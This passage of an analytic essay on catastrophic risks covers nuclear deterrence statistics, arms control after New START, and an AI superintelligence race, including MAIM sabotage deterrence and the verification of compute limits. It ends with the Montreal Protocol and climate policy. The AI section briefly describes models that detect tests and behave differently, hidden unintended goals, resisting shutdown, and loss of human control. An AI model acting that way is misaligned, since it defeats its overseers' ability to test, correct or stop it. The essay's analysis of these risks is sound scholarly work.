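The peace is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, which would have given it only about a 0.03 per cent chance of lasting this long. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the two lowest risks in the table. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Von Neumann's forecast looks much too confident, but the record cannot rule out a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century.

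The actual risk also varies over time. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1995, and a long-run average is a poor guide to a year in which the number of rivals or the available weapons have changed.

The evidence also suffers from survivorship bias. If any nuclear war would kill everyone, then anyone alive to look back would find no nuclear war in their past, however dangerous their world had been. Some philosophers conclude that people can learn almost nothing about the risk from such a record. Others reply that most observers would still be living in fairly safe worlds, because few dangerous worlds would have lasted that long.

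In this case the bias is probably modest, since most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. If a large number of worlds each had a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that halved the population, 44 per cent of them would have had no war after 81 years. Those worlds would contain 62 per cent of the people, so a randomly chosen person would be somewhat more likely to see a peaceful record than the table suggests. If a war killed only 15 per cent of the population, the worlds without war would contain 49 per cent of the people.

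### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country at most 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

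Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump at first said it sounded like a good idea. He later declined and called for a new treaty (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). His administration wants China to be part of it.

In January 2026 the nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads, 83 per cent fewer than at the peak. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The total has been falling because the United States and Russia have dismantled old warheads faster than they and others have deployed new ones. SIPRI expects this trend to reverse. Stockpiles available for use already grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

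China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. It has put hundreds of missiles into new silos, and by about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as the United States or Russia. A larger Chinese force is harder to destroy in a first strike, which should make China less worried about one. But it also gives American planners more to fear, and some Americans want to respond by putting more warheads on existing missiles. China's government says that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be about a quarter of either country's current stockpile.

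At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on cutting weapons (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). A week after the summit, the three governments still had no plans for separate consultations on nuclear risks, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026).

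Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued the same sentence jointly in 1985. Two years later they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and large cuts in long-range weapons followed in 1991 (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*). The precedent is only mildly encouraging, because American and Soviet negotiators were already discussing those weapons when the leaders met.

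The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with smaller steps. China could join the United States and Russia in warning one another before missile launches, and could set up a round-the-clock crisis centre like theirs. The three could later promise to stay within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to exceed anyway. Without verification, though, such a promise could become unstable.

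Both sides still have submarines at sea, so the end of New START did not give either a safe first strike. Its most serious effect may be that each government knows less about the other's forces. In the earlier calculation, fear grew because neither side was sure how the other saw its choices. Inspections and data exchanges cannot remove that doubt, but they can keep planners from assuming the worst about forces they could not otherwise count.

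### Deudney's case for mutual restraint

Deterrence leaves every country's survival dependent on the judgement of its rivals' leaders. The obvious alternative is a world state strong enough to disarm everyone, but its subjects would have no protection if it became a tyranny. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that people need not choose between these dangers. He argues that security requires restraints both on violence between states and on the power of any government over its own people.

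Deudney argues that people can live without a common authority as long as they are far enough apart that they cannot easily destroy one another. As weapons become faster and more destructive, people need shared restraints over a larger area. Gunpowder made small independent cities hard to defend, and he thinks nuclear missiles have done the same to even the largest states. Von Neumann had made a similar point in 1955, when he wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

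His alternative to both anarchy and empire is "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules them all. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The member states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own governments and militias, and the constitution divided central power so that no one could easily seize it.

For nuclear weapons, this means deep and mutual arms control. Governments might store warheads away from missiles and let foreign inspectors confirm it, so that nobody could launch an attack within minutes. An alarm that lasted only a few minutes, like the one in 1979, could not then cause a war. Such measures would also limit one leader's power to decide the fate of millions without consulting anyone, which Deudney regards as a despotic feature of nuclear states.

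If rival states stored their warheads apart from their missiles, whichever side reassembled its weapons first in a crisis might gain a brief advantage, and the fear of falling behind could start a race to reassemble. The stored weapons would therefore have to be well hidden or protected, and inspectors would have to detect reassembly early enough for the other side to respond.

Deudney's historical example is also less encouraging than his argument requires. When the American states formed their union, they shared a language and had recently fought a war of independence together. The union still broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Nuclear rivals have much less in common, and a breakdown among them could kill far more people.

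The superpowers' own record is better evidence. They limited missile defences, inspected each other's bases and made most of their arms reductions without a world government or much trust. That makes mutual restraint more realistic than the failure of the Baruch Plan might suggest. But they adopted only parts of what Deudney proposes, and either could still withdraw from their agreements. The missile defence treaty ended because one government withdrew, and New START expired because the two governments did not agree on a replacement.

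## The race for superintelligence and proposals to restrain it without war

Some strategists fear that artificial intelligence will undermine nuclear deterrence by giving one country a large, sudden lead over its rivals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in every field that matters strategically. Experts disagree about whether and when anyone will build it.

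The lead could come suddenly because AI can help design better AI, which might then design its own successor even faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think we may already be seeing its early stages, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

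If progress did become that fast, a country one year ahead might gain what would normally be decades of military research. It might learn to track every enemy submarine, or build a missile shield good enough to make a first strike look safe. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. But if a government thinks a rival's lead is likely enough to be decisive, it has a reason to rush its own project or attack the rival's in self-defence. The race is therefore a possible Type-2a vulnerability.

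### Three dangers of a race

Developers might lose control of the system they are racing to build. Training rewards an AI for what it does but reveals little about why it does it, so a system may pass every test and still have a goal that its makers never intended. Advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could harm people without being hostile, just by using resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop them from switching it off. How likely this is remains controversial.

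Rivalry makes loss of control more likely because safety work takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). If rivals are willing to drop every precaution, the leading team can spend no more time on safety than the length of its lead without being overtaken. Suppose the chance of losing control starts at 50 per cent and halves with every six months of safety work. A team with an 18-month lead can bring it down to about 6 per cent, but if two teams are level, neither has time to reduce it. The model also shows that openness could increase the danger, because teams that know exactly how close their rivals are may take more risks than teams that have to guess.

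A race could also lead to war, since states have sometimes attacked a rival that seemed about to overtake them. Rendall and his co-authors see several reasons to doubt that AI would cause this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and China and the United States would each be attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where China and the United States might fight. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both governments could enter a crisis expecting to win.

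Even if nobody lost control of superintelligence and no war broke out, one government, company or person could end up with permanent power over everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, but AI could do much of their work.

Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, a project with no competitors would have time to be careful, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

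### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the methods they had in mind were cyberattacks on data centres and, if necessary, physical strikes on computers and power supplies.

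*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from an earlier version of the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium on advanced AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky proposed using force to uphold an agreement, whereas MAIM could arise without one.

A government that wanted to sabotage a project would first have to find it. A large data centre is visible from space and can use as much electricity as a city, and spies or hackers may be able to learn what goes on inside. Better algorithms are much easier to hide than data centres.

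The government would then have to judge how close the project was to superintelligence. Abecassis points out that the threat depends on there being a level of progress that outsiders can recognise and stop in time. Even good intelligence could mislead the government. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is close to superintelligence, and that analysts identify 80 per cent of those but also raise the alarm over 20 per cent of the others. Only about 17 per cent of their alarms would be correct, and a government that acted on every one would usually attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

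AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply from the proposal's supporters, focuses on the point at which a country gives AI systems broad freedom to design their successors with minimal human oversight. Even the country's allies would then have reason for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This threshold is clearer than a score on a capability test. But AI companies already use AI in their research and can reduce human oversight gradually, so there may be no single day on which a project passes it.

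Critics also doubt that governments would act even if they had the facts. Abecassis argues that states may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures, as does Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Supporters reply that national security officials will understand the stakes. The nuclear record gives some support to each side. Israel bombed Iraqi and Syrian reactors, but neither country could have answered with nuclear weapons, and the United States did not attack the Soviet programme even while it was the only nuclear power.

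Nuclear deterrence works even when retaliation is unlikely, because retaliation would be so terrible. Sabotage does far less harm, so it has to be much more likely to succeed if it is to deter a country from building superintelligence. Suppose a country would gain 100 units from building superintelligence and lose 50 if someone wrecked the project. Trying would still be worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage was above two-thirds. If the country would instead lose 10,000 units in a nuclear attack, a 1 per cent chance of attack would be enough to deter it. A saboteur with an 80 per cent chance of success at each of three steps (finding the project, judging it correctly and disabling it) would succeed only about half the time, which is below the two-thirds needed for deterrence in this example.

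A successful attack would probably only delay the danger, because the victim could rebuild. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently. They still consider it promising, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive lead was imminent. Under mutual deterrence, countries would slow each other down instead of speeding up to stay ahead, as they do in an ordinary race.

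The last condition is that both sides can keep the conflict limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that governments agree in advance on how responses rank in severity, starting with covert sabotage. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. But a country that fears cyberattacks will strengthen its defences against them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

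MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack, whereas during the Cold War both sides were safer if their weapons could survive one. MAIM also threatens countries that have attacked nobody, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, therefore describes MAIM's threat as preventive sabotage.

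Two of those authors have since supported alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry, and the systems that support it, better able to withstand attack. Rivals would then gain less by striking first, and Americans would have less reason to panic about coming second. The strategy works only if a country can survive a rival's lead. Stronger data centres would not help much if superintelligence gave its owner decisive power within months.

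MAIM is therefore most plausible as a way to delay a large, visible project, if hackers can damage it without killing anyone. It would be a poor basis for lasting peace, because a rival might see a cyberattack on its most valuable research as the start of a war, even if the attacker wanted only to cause a delay.

### Whether one side should try to win

Aschenbrenner proposed in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard and stay ahead. It could then use part of its lead for safety work and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a serious argument, because even an 18-month lead could leave time for a great deal of that work.

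For the plan to work, the United States would have to keep its lead, choose to give some of it up, and avoid provoking an attack in the meantime. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable harm. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that these conditions would be met. They also note that the Trump administration has spoken of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. A project run by a coalition of allies might be harder for one leader to take over than a purely American one, but it would look just as threatening to China.

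Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more general case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the belief driving the race also makes it extremely dangerous. People want to race because they think superintelligence would give its owner decisive power. If that is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses, each side has a strong reason to neglect safety, and the winning government gains power that could destroy democracy at home.

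They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust. To see why this matters, put rough values from 0 to 100 on the possible outcomes for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 80 | 10 |
| Country races | 60 | 30 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because victory brings a high risk of war or loss of control. With these values, the country should do the same as its rival, and restraint is the better choice when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. If inspections would warn the country early enough for it to catch up, holding back while the rival races might be worth 25 instead of 10. Restraint would then make sense even if the rival were only 20 per cent likely to hold back.

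Someone who thinks a lone winner would be fairly safe might value racing alone at 90. The country should then race whether or not its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and early warning would not change it. The two camps therefore disagree largely about how dangerous winning would be.

It also matters whether China is racing, as many people in the United States assume. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and his co-authors see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Public behaviour is weak evidence of secret intentions. Even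 if China is not racing now, its leaders might start because they believe that the Americans are.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the AI competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. He scores a country by its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that arrived first but managed these badly could end up behind a more careful one. This is a good argument for safety if the advantages of AI build up gradually, but it would do little to persuade anyone who expected the first superintelligence to decide the outcome.

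### What inspectors could check

If early warning makes restraint easier, governments could agree to limit AI development and check that others comply. Computing power is the most practical thing to limit. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make them. A site with 100,000 such chips would draw well over 100 megawatts.

| What governments might limit | How well outsiders can check it now | How a country could cheat |
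|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Well, using satellite images and power use | Spread the work among smaller sites |
| Stocks of advanced chips | Roughly, using production and customs records | Smuggle chips or buy them through front companies |
| What the chips are doing | Poorly, without seeing secret data | Disguise a training run as ordinary use |
| What a model can do | Partly, using tests that its developer permits | Keep the best model hidden |
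| Better algorithms | Hardly at all | Develop them in secret |

The third row describes the most difficult technical problem. A company that trains a model by having it attempt millions of tasks runs the model much as its customers do, so training and ordinary use can look alike from outside. Researchers have proposed tamper-resistant devices that would record samples of each chip's work for inspectors to check later. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But this would work only if the records were genuine and inspectors knew about every chip. States would also have to accept checks on computers that may hold military secrets. No international agreement on AI relies on such a system yet.

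A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a project that first needed 100,000 chips would need about 1,200 four years later. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites, which is the problem Toner identified with stopping the spread of dangerous models. Rendall and his co-authors expect algorithmic progress to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verified limits could therefore give safety researchers several years but could not hold back the technology indefinitely without very intrusive monitoring.

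Some proposals would go further and put advanced AI research under an international monopoly, as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy. They face many of the same obstacles, including the question of which country gives up its lead before the controls are working.

Rivals could cooperate on safety without agreeing to any limit on AI development. No government wants its enemy to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one country finds a reliable way to control advanced AI and publishes it, others will probably adopt it. This sharing has limits, because some methods that make an AI more obedient also make it more useful to an army.

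### A balance among many holders of AI

If nobody wins the race or agrees to stop, several states and companies may end up with AI of similar strength. Optimists think such a multipolar world could be stable. Rapid growth might leave countries with less to fight over, and AI could help them monitor arms control and make promises they cannot easily break. Espionage might erase any lead before anyone could use it. If an AI system escaped its owners' control, others would have powerful systems to contain it with.

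This requires that no holder gets far ahead and that defence keeps up with attack. Having more holders also creates more chances of a serious mistake. If ten projects each had a 5 per cent chance of losing control in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40 per cent. Whether one failure would be catastrophic depends on how well the other projects could contain it. If they all relied on similar models, the same flaw could affect several of them at once.

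People might also lose control gradually, without any system escaping. A company that lets AI make its decisions may grow faster than one that waits for human managers, and an army that does so may react faster. If organisations run entirely by AI started with 1 per cent of the economy and grew by 20 per cent a year, while all others grew by 5 per cent, the AI-run organisations would have half the economy after about 34 years, even if no existing organisation changed its methods. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could take over those roles, people would lose much of their bargaining power.

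Rendall and his co-authors add that states that do not prioritise power are likely to lose influence to those that do. This could lead to catastrophe even if every AI does what its owner wants. They also point out that an AI with the right goals might not keep them if it had to compete with powerful AIs that had the wrong ones.

Delegation would not always lead to this result. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people could still reverse it if they kept alternatives to the AI systems, institutions able to change the arrangement, and real authority over important decisions.

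Whether human oversight lasts depends on how much of a disadvantage it would be. Laws and customers could easily preserve it if it cost a company 1 per cent of its profits, but a government would be unlikely to keep it if that meant losing a war, unless its rivals kept it too. Governments could agree to do so, but each would need to verify that the others were complying, which raises the difficulties of inspection again.

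### Promises made in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to limit how capable its models become.

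On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

At a meeting in Washington in September, Trump and Xi had already agreed to set up a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

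On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An incident channel could help with false alarms. For example, a government might be less likely to treat a cyberattack as an act of war if it learned that the attack came from a runaway AI.

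The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. The promise Bessent described would not slow the race, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a military computer was advising an officer or deciding for him.

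The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

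None of these promises limits the training of new models or gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre. The United States can enforce its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it tightened shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. But they bind only one side, and China threatened countermeasures. The restrictions may slow Chinese AI, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to think their country is in a race.

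## The ozone treaty and harms caused by many small actions

Governments have done far better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer, than they have so far with AI. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they ended almost all CFC production without a world authority or threats of war. The protocol is the clearest success against what Bostrom calls a Type-2b danger, in which a great many people each do slight damage for a small private gain.

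### How a safe gas became dangerous

Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and are hardly toxic, so manufacturers also put them in aerosol sprays, air conditioners and foam. By the mid-1980s the world was making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are stable enough to reach it. dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026) explains that they drift through the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

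The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, explains that the thinning is worst there because a ring of strong winds traps very cold air, where clouds form and speed up the destruction.

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year. In their model, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Such a loss would have been terrible for health and harvests, but nobody has shown that it would have killed 15 per cent of humanity. CFCs also fall short of a true Type-2b vulnerability because governments dealt with them through ordinary diplomacy, without changing the world order.

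### Small gains and shared losses

Besides his example of "worse global warming", Bostrom considers how large the private gain from a ruinous action would have to be for people to take it. He guesses that a gain of perhaps less than 1 per cent of income could induce half of humanity to act.

Suppose that civilisation is ruined if four billion people take some action, that each of them gains $100 by it, and that ruin would cost every person on Earth the equivalent of $1 million. Each of the four billion causes one four-billionth of the ruin, which amounts to about a fortieth of a cent of harm to themselves and $2 million of harm to all eight billion people combined. A purely selfish person would take the $100, but someone who cared equally about everyone would refuse it.

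Real people are somewhere in between. In the 1970s many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before their government banned most of them in 1978. But world production was growing again by the mid-1980s, because growth in other uses and other countries offset the fall in American spray use.

Governments have a stronger reason to act than individuals do. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people suffers roughly 5 per cent of the harm it causes, a far larger share than any one consumer bears. Its government can also regulate a handful of factories instead of appealing to millions of shoppers. But roughly 95 per cent of the harm still falls on foreigners, so governments may do too little unless they can agree to act together.

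### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

The treaty that governments adopted on 16 September 1987 required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Its members could tighten the schedule as the science improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

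Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out of the treaty, and later to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals in poorer ones.

The economist Scott Barrett analysed this design in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state is better off inside it than outside, given what the others are doing. Barrett's theory implies that most environmental treaties will not be self-enforcing if they only require every member to pollute less.

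Suppose that 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 9.5 units, and that each cut benefits every country, including the one making it, by 1 unit. If all of them cut, each is better off by 90.5 units. A country that cuts alone loses 8.5. Ten countries could form a stable treaty, because each gets benefits of 10 for a cost of 9.5, and if one left, cutting would no longer be worthwhile for the other nine. But an eleventh country would not join, because it gains 10 units by staying out and would gain only 1.5 by joining.

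Now suppose that members and outsiders stop trading with each other, and that a country loses 0.2 units for each trading partner it gives up. Once 71 of the other 99 countries have joined, an outsider loses 14.2 units and a member only 5.6. The 8.6 difference exceeds the 8.5 a country saves by staying out, so joining becomes the better choice. Each new member then increases the loss from staying out, until every country has joined. With 70 members or fewer, no country would join on its own, so it helps for a treaty to start with a large group. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

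Such a threat works only if members would carry it out. Barrett argues that they would have, because if they had kept trading with non-members, CFC factories could have moved to those countries, taking business from members and undoing the environmental gain.

The United States, the largest consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, had good reason to cut its use even if no other country did. Barrett cites an official American estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. Those totals depend heavily on the money value that officials put on a life, but the benefits exceed the cost by so much that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off.

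The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to judge, because a threat that works is seldom carried out. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the fund, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough for countries with large home markets. Every country has since joined.

### What the treaty has achieved

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds slowly. CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, has an average lifetime of about 52 years in the air, so half of any amount released is still there 36 years later. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000 the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

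The WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Some recent estimates for the Antarctic are later, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

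The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American agency NOAA (2026) attributes the increase to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. The same weather would have produced a hole roughly 10 to 20 per cent larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

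One cause of delay is a treaty exemption that still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more escapes than scientists expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could set recovery back by up to a decade.

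### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

The most serious known breach came to light in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at NOAA, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was probably making it secretly.

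Campaigners and journalists soon found factories in China using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China. They traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to that region, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

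The Chinese government inspected factories and closed some illegal producers. Two studies published in 2021 found that by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise, and that eastern China accounted for at least 60 per cent of the fall. The other treaty members imposed no penalty on China. It probably helped that the government had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers, and that it could not plausibly deny measurements made in two neighbouring countries.

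Enforcement therefore worked, but nobody reported the rise until about six years after it began, and scientists could find the source only because they happened to have stations in the right place. Much of the world has none nearby. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed building more in poorly covered regions, but could not agree on the arrangements or on new measures against illegal trade. Measurements of the air also show more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

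Funding is also shrinking. The treaty's technical panel estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds. The previous three-year round was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

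### Why carbon is harder

No climate treaty has come close to this record. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and it is unclear whether the total has stopped rising. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the UN's estimate that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is far below the 15 or 20 degrees in Bostrom's example, but well above the limits governments set in the 2015 Paris Agreement, from which the United States has withdrawn.

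The number of governments that matter is not so different for ozone and climate, although people often explain the difference in results by the number of polluters. A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and the American firm Du Pont alone made about a quarter, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels, directly or indirectly. But the G20 members, excluding the African Union, produce 76 per cent of emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). If cutting emissions were cheap, 20 or so governments could do most of what is needed.

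Cost is the better explanation. The refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and the companies that made CFCs could hope to profit from the substitutes. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a country that depends on oil exports has nothing comparable to sell instead. Trade restrictions are also harder to use, because making almost any product releases some carbon. Refusing to trade with every country outside a climate treaty would cost the members so much that few would believe the threat. In 2026 the European Union began applying a milder measure, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods.

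CFCs were also easier to restrict because their harm was visible. Voters understood skin cancer, and rich countries with many fair-skinned people expected many cases. Much of the damage from climate change, by contrast, will fall on poorer countries and later generations. But visible harm doesn't fully explain the treaty, because negotiators signed it before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. That proof did more to speed up the later, stricter cuts.

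Governments mostly know who is emitting carbon but have not agreed to make them stop, so measurement matters less than one might expect. Officials can estimate most of a country's fossil emissions quite well from the fuel it burns, even though carbon dioxide is harder to trace in the air than CFCs are. CFCs have no natural source, so any unexplained rise points to a factory somewhere, whereas plants and oceans exchange huge amounts of carbon dioxide with the air.

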